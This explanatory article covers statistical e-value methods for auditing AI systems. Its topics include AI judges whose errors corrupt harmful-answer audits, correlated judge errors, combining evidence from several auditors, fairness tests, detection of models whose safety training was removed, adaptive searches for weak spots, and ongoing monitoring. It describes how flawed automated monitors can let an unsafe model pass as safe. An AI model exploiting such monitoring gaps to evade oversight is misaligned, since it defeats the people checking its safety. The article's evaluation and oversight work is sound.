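Auditors often have another AI model grade the answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Suppose the model under test gives harmful answers to 1.5% of prompts, so the null of "at most 2%" is true. The judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the rate an auditor will observe:

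observed rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers flagged.

Here that is 0.015 × 1 + 0.985 × 0.02, or about 3.5%. Every auditor who uses this judge will see roughly this rate, even if they draw fresh prompts carefully. With the usual bet on 5%, log wealth rises by about 0.0018 per prompt on average. This is slow, but as prompts accumulate, pooled wealth grows without limit even though the null is true.

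The table shows how often the product ends at 20 or more when each auditor runs 200 prompts. A valid test would have at most 5% in every row.

| Audits multiplied | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 91% |

Given the judge's error rates, the results of these audits are independent, and their product accumulates evidence as it should. But the evidence is against the claim that the *judge* flags at most 2% of answers, and that claim is false. Learning from earlier audits makes the problem worse. An auditor who reads that the observed rate was 3.5%, and bets on that instead of 5%, increases log wealth about two and a half times as fast. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because a single 200-prompt e-value has an expected value of about 86 under this judge, and the average of many such e-values tends towards that number.

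A judge that misses harmful answers causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous. If the true rate is 2.5% and the judge misses 40% of harmful answers, auditors will observe 1.5%. An auditor whose null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe (a rate of at least 2%) and who bets on 1.5% will eventually reject the null and declare the model safe.

An ordinary margin of error does not account for an evaluator's mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how well eight models withstand prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Its developers withheld each model's results on individual hazards, partly because the automated evaluator's error rate was still above their target. The evaluator also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin of error the developers could publish would have reflected sampling variation alone.

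### Do different judges make different mistakes?

If AI judges erred independently, auditors could use a majority vote among several judges to correct individual mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges err independently, using nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators.

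On the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which Kohli turns into an effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

By this formula, a panel of similar judges provides at most about 2.6 independent votes, however many judges it has. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on the other two datasets the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine truly independent judges.

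Other studies also find correlated errors between models. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, estimates that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so switching to another company's model helps, but not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so more accurate judges may not be more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a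 different kind of automated judge.

Judges can disagree often and still make correlated errors. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on only 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often contradicted one another about safety, which seems to be some evidence against correlated errors, and that they were poor at spotting unsafe advice in fields such as finance.

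None of these studies measured how much judges' errors overlap in harmful-answer audits, and people disagree on many of Kohli's items, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, using judges from different companies, such as OpenAI and Google, is not enough reason to assume that two auditors' errors are independent. An analyst also can't treat nine judges' e-values on the same outputs as "2.2 e-values" and multiply accordingly, because an average correlation doesn't establish that the result has an expected value of at most 1. Averaging the e-values works if each one is valid, but judge error can make them invalid.

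### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, the auditor can adjust the null hypothesis to account for them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the permitted rate of harmful answers with the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a model exactly at the limit. In the example, that is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.96%. The observed rate of 3.5% is below this, so someone betting against the corrected null loses money on average, as they should. The correction reduces power somewhat. If the true rate is 5%, the auditor needs very roughly 320 prompts to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 180 with a perfect judge.

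In practice, auditors have to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct the estimated rate, and Feng and colleagues use one to correct a test.

The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects the observed rate to (0.0347 − 0.02) / 0.98, recovering the true rate of 1.5%. Feng and colleagues make their test stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. All the practical methods they compared had less power than a test that used the exact rates.

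Uncertainty about the judge's false-flag rate matters a great deal when harmful answers are rare. Suppose people label 500 answers, about 490 of them harmless, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. That 2% estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, but raising the true rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 2% would change the observed rate by only 0.5 points. Scoring another million answers with the same judge would not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from the human labels. Two auditors who rely on the same 500 labels also share any error in the estimate, so they should average their e-values or collect separate labels.

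Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, avoid having to model the judge's errors. The judge scores every answer, and a lottery decides which answers a person also checks. Let π be the probability that a person checks a given answer. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

- judge's score + (human label − judge's score) / π, if a person checks the answer
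- judge's score, if nobody does.

Suppose the judge scores a harmless answer as 1 (harmful), and a person checks it with probability π = 20%. The corrected score is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4 if the person checks it and 1 otherwise. The average is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0, the right label. The same calculation works for any judge, including a panel whose members all fail on the same answers. The auditor may choose π based on the judge's score and all earlier results, but must fix it before seeing the human label and never set it to zero.

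An e-process built on these corrected scores tests the true rate. Auditors who draw fresh prompts and run separate lotteries can therefore multiply their e-values even if they all use the same judge. A better judge reduces the number of human labels needed, but the test is valid even with a poor one. Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. A test for rare harms could need a very different number.

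All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. In the exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts while labelling, which may have biased their labels towards the judges' mistakes. Hiding the verdicts would be safer. Estimated error rates can also go out of date when a provider updates the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes e-values anchored to human labels to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system under test.

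### When someone who knows more decides when to stop

Even with a perfect judge, an e-process can fail if the wrong person decides when to stop. Its guarantee covers decisions that use only the auditor's information set, meaning everything the auditor knows at the time. (Mathematicians call the growing record of such information a filtration.)

Suppose an auditor has a wealth of 1 and is about to make a fair bet on whether one more answer is harmful. A coordinator already knows the result because another auditor has scored the same answer, and stops the audit before the bet unless the answer is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is 2%, the auditor ends with 2.5 with probability 2% and with 1 otherwise. The expected wealth is 1.03 rather than 1 because the coordinator has removed the losses.

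The extra knowledge doesn't have to be about the future. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2026) simulated a test of whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random, meaning that the entries are independent and have the same distribution. The bettor sees only a score between 0 and 1 for how each entry compares with those before it, not the entries themselves. Some randomness is added to the scores to break ties. If the sequence is random, the scores are uniform and the bet is fair.

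Choe and Ramdas generated random sequences with 30% ones and stopped each at the first run of five zeros. Someone who sees only the scores could not apply this rule. Over 10,000 runs, the average wealth on stopping was 1.39, though it should have been at most 1. Zeros tended to get high scores, and the bettor was betting on high scores, so each zero raised wealth by roughly 15% on average. Stopping after five zeros therefore meant stopping after a run of gains.

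A similar problem could arise if two auditors monitor the same stream of conversations with a deployed model, where the first reads the full transcripts and the second sees only a summary score for each. If the first auditor decides when both stop, the second auditor's wealth may no longer be an e-value, and the average of the two may not be one either.

Choe and Ramdas solve this with an adjuster, a function that shrinks an e-process enough to make it valid for someone who knows more. Their rule is to adjust first and then average. Take the highest wealth M that the less informed auditor has reached so far, and replace it with

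A(M) = (M − 1 − ln M) / (ln M)².

The analyst can then average the adjusted wealth with the better informed auditor's current wealth, which needs no adjustment, using weights fixed in advance. If each auditor knows something the other doesn't, both wealths need adjustment. In the simulation, the adjusted wealth averaged 0.60 at stopping.

The adjustment divides the peak M by roughly the square of its logarithm. An alternative adjuster, √M − 1, grows more slowly but gives larger values for the modest peaks that small audits are likely to reach.

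| Highest wealth reached | A(M) | √M − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 118 | 99 |

Choe's summary for the University of Chicago calls the loss of evidence from adjustment "relatively small". That is fair for long data streams, where wealth can reach the millions, but an audit whose wealth has just reached 20 loses almost all its evidence. In one of Choe and Ramdas's simulations, with a moderate departure from randomness, the adjusted average rejected the null in 65% of runs, compared with 84% for the invalid unadjusted average. With larger departures, both rejected it in every run. Choe and Ramdas also prove that any increasing function of the highest wealth that works for every e-process must be an adjuster, although other approaches may do better in particular problems.

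In compensation, the adjusted value never falls, because it depends on the peak. Suppose the auditor with the transcripts has a wealth of 12, and the other auditor peaked at 100 and has since dropped to 30. The naive average is 21, which looks like a rejection. The second auditor's adjusted value is 4.5, so the adjusted average is (12 + 4.5)/2 = 8.25.

Choe and Ramdas also describe the method as a game between a forecaster, who represents the null, and two skeptics. In each round, the forecaster announces probabilities for the next outcome, and each skeptic places a fair bet using only their own information. Both update their wealth after seeing the outcome. An outsider who sees everything the skeptics see backs each with half a dollar and receives half of each skeptic's adjusted peak wealth. Choe and Ramdas call this "cooperative skepticism". The outsider never multiplies the skeptics' wealth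 together, because both bet on the same outcomes.

### When no adjustment is needed

Auditors who only need a decision can often do without adjusters. Under the null hypothesis, Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 to 5%, and this bound holds no matter who chooses when to stop or what they know. Two auditors on the same stream can reject the null if either one's wealth ever reaches 40, since each then has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. In the example above, the peak of 100 would have been enough. The adjusted average is for reporting an e-value, perhaps so that a later auditor with fresh data can multiply it.

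Auditors can also avoid the problem by each using only their own information to decide when to stop. An analyst can then average their final e-values without adjustment, even if the auditors worked on the same data.

Finally, extra knowledge does no harm if it is independent of the audit's data. Knowing the result of a coin toss doesn't help anyone time a bet on a model's next answer. Neither does knowing another auditor's results on separately drawn prompts, provided the null hypothesis fixes the probabilities for each new draw. The three auditors in the running example could therefore share every result as it came in, let a coordinator who sees all the results decide when to stop, and still multiply their e-values without adjustment.

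## What have e-value audits of AI systems shown so far?

The auditors in the running example are invented. In the published studies, a single research team usually runs a test on data whose right answers it already knows, so it can count how often the test is wrong. The earliest studies are about fairness, and the later ones are about language models.

### Betting on a gap between two groups

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) tests the null hypothesis that a model's average output is the same for two groups of people. If an auditor compares only people with the same actual outcome, such as those who defaulted on a loan, this null corresponds to a fairness criterion called equality of opportunity.

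In each round the auditor sees the model's output for one person from each group, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies wealth by

1 + λ × (output for group A − output for group B).

A positive λ is a bet that group A gets higher outputs, and a negative λ is a bet that group B does. With λ = 0.5, outputs of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B raise wealth by 10%, and the reverse lowers it by 10%. If the null is true, the differences average zero, so wealth doesn't grow on average. An online learning rule starts λ at zero and updates it before each round, using only earlier pairs and keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

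If the true gap is Δ, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds before rejection is at most a constant times

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)).

Halving the gap Δ makes the audit a little more than four times as long. In the worst case, no test of this kind can shorten the audit by more than a factor of about ln(1/Δ²).

They tried the method on three datasets.

| Data | Groups compared | Gap in average output |
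|---|---|---|
| Credit default | With and without university-level education | 0.034 |
| US census | With and without sight problems | 0.09 |
| Health insurance (synthetic) | Men and women | 0.061 |

At α = 5%, the bound is nearly nine times as large for the credit gap as for the census gap.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces so large a gap. They ran two versions of the permutation test repeatedly as data came in. The first used the full α for every batch, without correcting for repeated testing. It occasionally rejected sooner than the betting test, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The second halved α with each batch, which protects against false alarms, but it was slower than the betting test.

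This correction is so strict that, at α = 5%, the tenth batch has to reach significance at 0.005%. Medical trials use better-calibrated schedules for interim looks, and Chugg and colleagues deliberately left other sequential tests out of their comparison. Their results therefore show only that betting beats common improvised practice, and leave open how it compares with a well-designed alternative.

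The halving method also failed when Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds. The permutation test's false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10%, the highest α they tried, because shuffling is valid only when the order of the data doesn't matter. The betting test kept its false-alarm guarantee.

An auditor can also use data that over-represent some people by weighting each output to compensate, provided the chance of selecting each person is known. In the insurance data, one sampling scheme drew 70% of people from a single region. The audit took longer than it did with a representative sample, but it still outperformed permutation tests that used a representative sample. Auditors with different sampling schemes could therefore test the same null hypothesis, as long as each weights the data back to the same population.

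The other feature is a final randomized test for an auditor who runs out of budget. Suppose the auditor's wealth is 6 at that point. The auditor may draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if 6 ≥ U/α, which at α = 5% happens 30% of the time. This stays within the permitted false-alarm rate but works only once, so Chugg and colleagues advise waiting if more data might arrive. An auditor who hopes that others will continue the audit should skip the draw and publish the wealth of 6.

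### Detecting a change in a language model

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar bet to text. A regulator, for example, might want to know whether a deployed model still behaves like the version it certified. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring tool rates each answer from 0 to 1, here for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores have the same distribution. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches, turns each score into a number, and the difference between the two numbers serves as the bet described above. The network can detect changes in the spread of the scores as well as in their average.

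Richter and colleagues took three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and removed their safety training to different degrees, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. Comparing a model with itself gave false-alarm rates below 5%. But they repeated that check only 24 times, and a single false alarm would give a rate of about 4%, so the proof is better evidence for the error guarantee than the experiment is.

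The auditor can also allow a small change, up to ε, by dividing each round's winnings by e^ε. The test measures a change by the largest gap that any network of the chosen type could find. If ε is zero, two auditors using different types of network test the same null hypothesis and can multiply their e-values. If ε is above zero, a change that is within ε for one type of network may exceed ε for the other, so auditors who want to pool their results would have to agree on the network type as well as on ε.

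### Searching for a weak spot

The tests so far concern an average that the auditor chose in advance. In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues instead let the auditor search for problems. Their study is the most direct attempt yet to adapt e-values to the way people test AI systems.

The null hypothesis is that the system's average accuracy is at least q, such as 85%, on every group that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs, such as 5%. The auditor fixes both thresholds before testing. For each case, the auditor uses everything seen so far to choose a group of at least the minimum size, then draws one input from it at random and grades the system's answer. If the null is true, the answer is correct with probability at least q whichever group the auditor chose, so a bet on a lower rate can't be profitable on average.

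The auditor must draw prompts at random within the group, because betting on hand-picked prompts gives no guarantee against false alarms. A system that scores 95% on every sizeable group can still fail on a few nasty prompts that an expert writes by hand. Those failures may be important, but they don't contradict the null hypothesis. The random-draw requirement therefore excludes much red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke the worst behaviour.

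Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of betting. The simplest is a likelihood ratio that compares the pass mark with a fixed alternative accuracy. If the pass mark is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 60%, each wrong answer multiplies wealth by 0.40/0.15, about 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, about 0.71. If the auditor tests only a group with 60% accuracy from the start, wealth reaches 20 after very roughly 16 cases.

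The second way replaces the fixed 60% with an estimate from earlier answers, updated before each case. E-values allow this, just as they allow one auditor to learn from another's report.

### Hedging against a slow start

An auditor who doesn't know which group the system does badly on will spend some time betting on the wrong groups. Suppose the first 30 cases come from groups where the system does well, and 29 answers are right. A bet on 60% accuracy then reduces wealth to about 0.0001. If the auditor next finds the group with 60% accuracy, wealth takes roughly 66 more cases to reach 20. It would take only 16 cases if the auditor started over at case 31, but choosing the starting point after seeing the results loses the guarantee.

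The other two methods hedge against this by spreading the stake over many possible starting points. Let E(j, t) be the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 at case j and has reached case t. The combined wealth is

E(t) = w₁E(1, t) + w₂E(2, t) + … + w_tE(t, t),

where the weights are fixed in advance and add up to 1 over all possible starting points. One version uses the fixed bet for each E(j, t), and the other uses the updated estimate. The idea comes from a procedure for detecting changes in a stream of data that Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed in the 1960s. The original has no weights. Without them, the sum has an expected value of up to t under the null, so it isn't an e-process. The weights bring the expected value down to at most 1.

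In the example, the auditor could put 2% of the stake on each of the first 50 cases. The share that starts at case 31 then has to grow a thousandfold for the total to reach 20, which takes about 38 cases instead of 66. The shares that start just before and after it also help a little. This method gives a slower result when the auditor is right from the start. A second auditor who has read the first one's report may know where to look, and could reasonably put the whole stake on case 1.

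### When has a system passed?

The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will settle permanently on failing groups within its budget of m cases. A system passes the audit when the e-value against this hypothesis reaches 1/α.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no test with an anytime-valid guarantee can usefully reject the auditor's null before case m. If a search hasn't found a failing group by case m − 10, for example, another search could have chosen the same groups up to that point and then settled on a failing group before the deadline. The data so far have the same distribution for both searches, so any test would reject equally often. The null is true for the second search, so that rate can be at most α, and the test's power before case m is therefore also at most α.

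The bet against the auditor's null therefore starts only at case m, and it is that the answers are *better* than the pass mark. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting m to the number of cases a typical user might try, or higher when the stakes are high.

The auditor may run both tests at the full α without correction. A search cannot find a failing group if none exists, so the two nulls cannot both be true and at most one false alarm is possible. Both nulls can be false if a weak spot exists but the search misses it, and the same system can then correctly fail one audit and pass another.

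A pass is also weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that at least one of the groups the search chose from case m onwards met the pass mark. The search could have found a bad group and then moved on to one that met the mark.

### What the simulations and the clinical audit found

The first experiment used the 448 questions in GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with simulated answers instead of a real model's. The pass mark was 85%, and the simulated system met it in biology and physics. Its accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the worst version, 60–77% in the mildest faulty version and 92–96% in a version with no fault. Zhou and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, with a limit of 250 cases.

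The adaptive auditor was a program that represented each question as a list of numbers, retrained a set of small neural networks after every graded answer, and drew its next question from the group with the lowest predicted scores. When no group's predicted scores were low enough, it explored instead. It was not given the subject of each question.

The weighted changepoint method with updated estimates had the highest power among the adaptive methods. Updating the estimate generally helped, but adding the changepoint made little difference when the bet was fixed. An auditor who already knew where the fault lay could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases, but this is the best case because a real auditor has to find the fault first.

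Two auditors with plans fixed in advance did much worse. One sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels, and the other relied on a model trained on 30 extra questions. Their searches were weak, so both often passed faulty systems.

When the system had no fault, no method reported one. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is within the permitted 5%. The better searches needed more cases to pass the system, which makes sense because they keep turning up the hardest groups, where the answers are only just good enough.

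The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, substance use and family contacts, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. With the pass mark at 83%, 11 of the 28 categories fell short.

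The weighted changepoint method with updated estimates again had the highest power and needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency. A single category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum group size, so a rejection required at least two weak categories or parts of several.

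Of these studies, this one comes closest to a working audit. It shows that a system can score 88% overall and still have serious weaknesses, and that an adaptive bettor can find them. But all 40 runs resampled the same 81 notes from one medical centre, and the labels existed before the audit began. Zhou and colleagues list testing the method with human auditors as future work, and nobody has yet reported results from such a test.

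### What two such auditors could combine

Suppose two auditors search the same system separately and end with wealth of 6 and 5 against the model's null. If they used the same pass mark, minimum group size, population of inputs and grading standard, and drew their cases separately, they can multiply these e-values to get 30 and reject at 5%. Their search methods can be completely different, with one betting mostly on chemistry and the other on physics, because the model's null covers both. The rejection shows that some sizeable group fails, but not which one.

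Auditors can combine e-values from audits with different pass marks and group sizes, but the product tests only the stricter claim, with the higher pass mark and the smaller groups. A system that scores at least 85% on every group also scores at least 80%, so an e-value against the 80% claim is valid against the 85% claim too. Similarly, a claim about all groups above 5% covers all groups above 10%. If one auditor used 85% and the other 80%, a product of 30 shows only that the system scores below 85% on at least one group.

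Audits that sample different populations are harder to combine. A group that makes up 6% of one hospital's patients may make up 1% of another's. An auditor who generates test cases with a language model, as Zhou and colleagues did in some of their simulations, samples from the cases that model tends to write. Multiplying e-values across populations tests only the global null hypothesis that the system meets the standard in all of them.

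E-values for passes can't be multiplied in this way, because each auditor's null is about a different search. Suppose auditor A has an e-value of 100 against the null that A's search would settle on a failing group, and auditor B has an e-value of 1.2 against the corresponding null for B's search. Their product of 120 rejects only the claim that both searches would settle on a failing group, so it shows that at least one of them would not. A's search may be poor, and B's may be about to find a failing group.

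To claim that the system passed both audits, the auditors should report the smaller e-value, here 1.2. If either search would settle on a failing group, that auditor's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the smaller of the two, because it can't exceed that auditor's. This works even if the audits share data. But under this rule, adding auditors never makes a joint pass easier to reach, whereas evidence of a fault can build up from several small audits.

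The exception is a theoretical case, which no finite budget guarantees, where the model's null and the auditor's null become exact opposites. Both auditors are then testing the same claim, so they can multiply the e-values from their passes.

### Estimating a score with fewer labels

Other work from 2026 uses e-values to estimate a language model's benchmark score from as few labels as possible. For each possible score from 0 to 100%, the method makes a separate series of bets that the true score is different. The scores whose bets haven't yet won enough to reject them form an anytime-valid interval.

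*CELEUS* (2026) combines this with two ways of using fewer labels. A small language model first guesses the result for every item in the pool, and the evaluator then checks the items whose guesses are most likely to be wrong. Each checked item corrects the guesses, with a weight that depends on its chance of selection, as in Gao and colleagues' lottery for correcting an AI judge.

The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide.

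| Benchmark | Items in pool | Standard e-value method | Without guesses or targeted checks | Full method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

A version that uses neither the small model nor targeted checks achieves more than half of the saving on each benchmark. It samples evenly without picking any item twice, and makes better use of the pool being finite. The full method saves only labels, because it still has to run the model under test on every item in the pool, so it suits evaluations in which human grading is the main expense.

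*CELEUS* also compares the e-value method with Cer-Eval, an earlier method without an anytime-valid guarantee. Cer-Eval uses the same data to group the items and to compute the interval. In a simulation designed to expose the problem with this reuse, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true score 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the e-value method.

The method is less promising for the small audits in the running example. An interval for the score on *future* prompts needs a margin to allow for luck in drawing the pool, and that margin depends only on the pool's size. With 450 prompts, it is about 7 percentage points either way, even if people grade every answer. Unless the score is close to 0 or 100%, an interval 5 points wide requires a pool of about 3,500 prompts. Even that interval can't reliably distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 2% from one of 5%.

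Two evaluators who sample separately from the same pool could combine their results by multiplying their bettors' wealth for each candidate score and keeping the scores that the product doesn't reject. They would still have to add the margin for the pool, because any sampling error in the pool affects both evaluators.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, then choose questions based on those predictions. In simulations with 500 questions, no rule for choosing questions was best throughout, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive.

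One reason is that a question with a small chance of selection needs a large corrective weight when it is selected. The bettor must then keep every stake small to avoid going into debt, so wealth grows slowly. Predictions were also less useful when the new model differed from the earlier ones, which an auditor of a new system should expect. Hsu and Shekhar found that wrong predictions hurt a likelihood-ratio method more than a simpler bet, although the likelihood-ratio method is the best possible when the predictions are exactly right.

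### The price of separate answers

The amount of evidence an audit needs depends heavily on how many separate conclusions it has to support. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, replayed published results in which two language models had answered the same MMLU questions. One scored about 80% and the other 70%, averaged over 57 subjects. A test on the pooled data needed a median of 305 questions, each put to both models, to establish which was better overall. A procedure that kept a valid interval for every subject and then combined the 57 intervals needed 30,385.

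The difference of about 99% overstates what pooling saves. Hait calls the subject-by-subject procedure deliberately conservative, because it divides the permitted error rate by 57 and then adds up 57 margins of error. The comparison also omits a sharper method for evaluators who sample by subject but need only the overall answer. Still, auditors who intend to pool should decide beforehand whether they want to know only that a model fails somewhere or also on which topics.

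Testing a claim that must hold under several conditions can take far fewer questions. Hait also tested whether the better model stayed ahead under three ways of weighting the subjects, one of which emphasised science and mathematics. The median number of questions needed was 185 to 205 for a single weighting and 285 for all three together. Each test could use the full α because the conclusion required all three to reject. The rule for joint passes uses the same logic.

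### No pooled audit yet

No published AI audit appears to have pooled e-values across organisations. Preprints since mid-2025 seem to include no example, though a company or government report could contain one. Each team in the studies above computed e-values from its own data, so any findings about validity and speed apply to single audits. The case for pooling still rests on the mathematics and on simulations such as Vovk and Wang's.

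A shortage of suitable audits may be part of the explanation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of AI components working together as a system, found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that most had no external, independent auditor. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single audit in Zhou and colleagues' GPQA simulations took about 15 minutes on two processor cores.

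## Can evidence be carried across monitoring periods and model versions?

Nobody seems to have pooled e-values across organisations, but an auditor who tests the same deployed model every month has a similar problem. Each month's result may be inconclusive by itself, so the auditor would like to combine the evidence from all of them.

Suppose the auditor draws 200 fresh prompts a month and bets on a harmful-answer rate of 5%, as before. The running product of the monthly e-values is an e-process, just as it was for successive auditors. Its null hypothesis is that the model met the standard in *every* month, so rejecting it shows that the model failed in at least one. A product that reaches 20 in June doesn't show that the model failed in June, because most of the growth may have come in March.

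As with separate auditors, each month's prompts must be fresh. An auditor who reruns one fixed benchmark can draw conclusions only about that benchmark's items, and even then a new random seed doesn't guarantee independent runs, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*.

### The problem of old good news

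A good record can delay the detection of a new fault. After 1,000 prompts (five months) at a true rate of 1%, the expected log wealth is about −21.6, so each dollar has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of its value. If the rate then rises to 5%, log wealth grows by about 0.016 per prompt. Recovering the 21.6 and gaining another 3.0, the logarithm of 20, takes about 1,510 prompts, or seven and a half months. A test started on the day of the change would need about 184 prompts, less than one month's supply.

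The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the test has lost most of its power to detect a new fault. After five good years, the product of the e-values would need more than six years of bad results to reach 20.

An auditor who updates the bet from past answers loses less in the good months, because an estimated rate of 1% gives no reason to bet. But an estimate averaged over all past answers rises slowly when the rate later increases. In the example, it would take about 333 more prompts to pass 2%.

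### Restarts and e-detectors

Restarting every month on a schedule is allowed, unlike picking the date afterwards, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With a 5% limit per month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%.

One remedy is to spread the stake over many start dates, as in Zhou and colleagues' weighted changepoint method. For example, the auditor could put 1/(j(j + 1)) of the stake on a bettor who starts in month j, which is 1/2 for month 1 and 1/6 for month 2. The chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays within 5%, but later bettors start with less money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo note in *E-detectors* (2022) that the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the date of the change.

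Their alternative is to give every bettor a full dollar. An e-detector is the sum, or the maximum, of the wealth of bettors who started at different dates. If L is the latest month's e-value, the updates are

new sum = L × (old sum + 1)

new maximum = L × (old maximum, or 1 if that is larger).

The table follows four invented months.

| Month | Harmful answers in 200 | Month's e-value | Plain product | Maximum | Sum |
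|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.034 | 0.0005 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.9 | 0.002 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.1 | 0.018 | 39 | 51 |

After month 4, both e-detectors are above 20, while the plain product is still close to zero. The weighted mixture stands at about 4.

The e-detector's speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Under the null, each bettor who has started adds at most 1 to the sum's expected value, so when the auditor stops, the expected sum is at most the expected number of months elapsed. An alarm requires a sum of at least 20, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. A monitor that runs for long enough may well raise one. The chance of a false alarm within the first n months is at most n/20, which for a whole year is a weak limit of 60%.

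For the earlier example, where the rate rises from 1% to 5% at the start of month 6, the rough figures are as follows.

| Method | Further prompts needed | Guarantee if the model always meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product, alarm at 20 | 1,510 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Weighted start dates, alarm at 20 | 410 | The same |
| E-detector, alarm at 60 | 250 | At least 60 months to a false alarm on average |
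| E-detector, alarm at 20 | 184 | At least 20 months to a false alarm on average |

If the change came after five years instead, the weighted method would need about 690 prompts, while the e-detector's figures would stay the same.

The guarantee against false alarms is measured in the same unit of time that the auditor uses to start new bettors. An auditor who starts one at every prompt and sets the alarm at 20 is guaranteed an average of only 20 prompts before a false alarm. Shin and colleagues tested their method on eight seasons of scores by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, with a guarantee of at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

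An e-detector seems better when an alarm only triggers a closer look. If an alarm could lead to a model being withdrawn, the weighted mixture's stronger guarantee is probably worth a few hundred extra prompts.

### A change is not always a failure

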